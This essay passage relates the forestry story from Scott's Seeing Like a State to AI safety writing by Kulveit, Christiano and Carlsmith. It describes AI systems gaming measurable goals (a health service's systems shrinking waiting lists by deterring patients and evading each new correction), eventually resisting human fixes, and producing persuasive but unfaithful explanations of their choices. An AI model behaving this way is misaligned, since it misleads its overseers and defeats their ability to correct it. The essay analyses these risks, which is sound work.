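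*James C Scott Seeing Like a State*, the LessWrong defence of planning, describes an engineer who gets a crashed service running again by restarting the database on a hunch. Later that day, she proposes an automatic fix so that nobody will have to guess next time. The post argues that people with plenty of practical knowledge often want to depend on it less, and that a Prussian plantation, however ugly, is more predictable than a natural forest. A commenter objected that such forests die over time. But an AI developer may reasonably make a similar trade-off, giving up some performance for a system that people can check. Kulveit writes that AlphaGo would play worse if it spent more of its computing power on the readable search and relied less on the network.

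One part of Scott's story applies to readable AI. The foresters changed the forest until it matched their tables, and developers could likewise train a program to produce reasoning that reads well. Kulveit imagines a version of AlphaGo that selects a few lines of play because they agree with its network's rating, then presents them as an explanation. A human player might find these lines convincing but would learn very little about why the program chose its move.

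### Getting what people can measure

Christiano's best-known account of AI risk, *What failure looks like* (2019), is closer to the forest story than the arguments about legibility are, although it does not depend on forests. He doubts the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity. In the first half of his alternative, machine learning makes people much better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe.

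The steps are roughly these:

1. Trial and error needs a score, so machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't.
2. As the systems improve, they push the measurable goals past the point where those goals match what people want.
3. People notice, choose better measures and add restrictions.
4. The systems become too complicated for people to correct unaided, so people use trial and error for the corrections too, which again means pursuing something measurable.
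5. In the end, a great many systems pursuing simple goals work against any large attempt to fix the problem.

Suppose a health service asks its AI systems to shorten waiting lists, and the systems do so by making the lists harder to join. When officials start counting the patients turned away, the systems discourage people from seeing a doctor at all. Each correction works until the systems find a way around it. After enough corrections, no official understands the whole arrangement, and another AI system has to judge whether it is working.

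Christiano described what would happen if researchers failed at "intent alignment", which means getting AI systems to try to do what people want. He didn't claim that every measured goal leads to disaster.

The forest illustrates the first three steps fairly well. The treasury measured timber, the plantations supplied it, and foresters later tried to repair the damage with nest boxes and ants. The forest has no equivalent of the fifth step, because spruce trees can't resist being replaced. It is therefore a precedent for the early part of Christiano's story, in which people can still change course, but it is little evidence about whether they would lose that ability. One reader of his post worried about telling a vivid story about one risk without stressing that there were many others. The forest story carries the same danger, especially for readers who know it from a single paragraph.

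### Cutting down a redwood

Joe Carlsmith's essay "On green", cross-posted to the EA Forum in 2024, makes a similar argument about control. He uses green, one of the colours in the card game Magic: The Gathering, to stand for nature, tradition and a willingness to let things be. Carlsmith thinks effective altruists and rationalists tend to be blind to whatever wisdom green has. This is odd, because the AI they fear is very far from green. They imagine a system that fills the universe with one kind of thing, which he compares to an invasive species and the monocultures it creates. He also sees several lines of safety research as attempts to put green into technical terms, including work on AI systems that optimise less hard or change the world as little as possible.

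Two of the usual defences of green match the two halves of the forest story. The blue defence is that nature is too complicated to steer safely, as later foresters learned about the soil. The white defence is that people who remake nature may violate the rights and interests of others, as happened to villagers who lost their pasture. Carlsmith accepts both but thinks they leave something out. To find it, he imagines someone casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber. The tree might contain a future vaccine, other people might enjoy it, and animals might need it, but none of these explains why the act seems wrong to him. He says he wishes he had a clearer account and that the feeling may simply be confused.

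Scott lists the many uses of an elm and objects in *Seeing Like a State* that the princes' view of the forest was a utilitarianism "confined to the direct needs of the state". A longer list of uses, including fodder and medicines, would largely answer that objection. Carlsmith, by contrast, suspects that even a complete list would miss something about the redwood. His essay is therefore a poor example of the forest story's influence, and its point about respect depends only on the redwood example.

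An earlier essay in the same series raises a harder problem for anyone who wants to use the forest as a warning about AI. Carlsmith lists planned economies, perfectly designed cities and altered ecosystems as familiar failures of control, and jokes that rationalists know about them from "some blog posts". He then discusses "Meditations on Moloch", which Scott Alexander wrote before he reviewed *Seeing Like a State*. Alexander argued that destructive competition would grind down everything people value unless they installed "a Gardener over the entire universe". He knew that central control risks producing another Stalin, but by the end of the essay he seemed willing to take much of that risk. He later made fun of planners and their rectangular grids, though his own plan was far more ambitious than theirs.

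The usual objection to planners is that they don't know enough. Carlsmith notes that people who expect superhuman AI also expect ignorance to become much less of an obstacle: "Maybe the communists just needed better AIs." An AI planner that understood roots and humus could have avoided the foresters' mistake and kept producing timber. But even with a perfect understanding of the forest, it could have decided that the villagers' pasture wasn't worth keeping.
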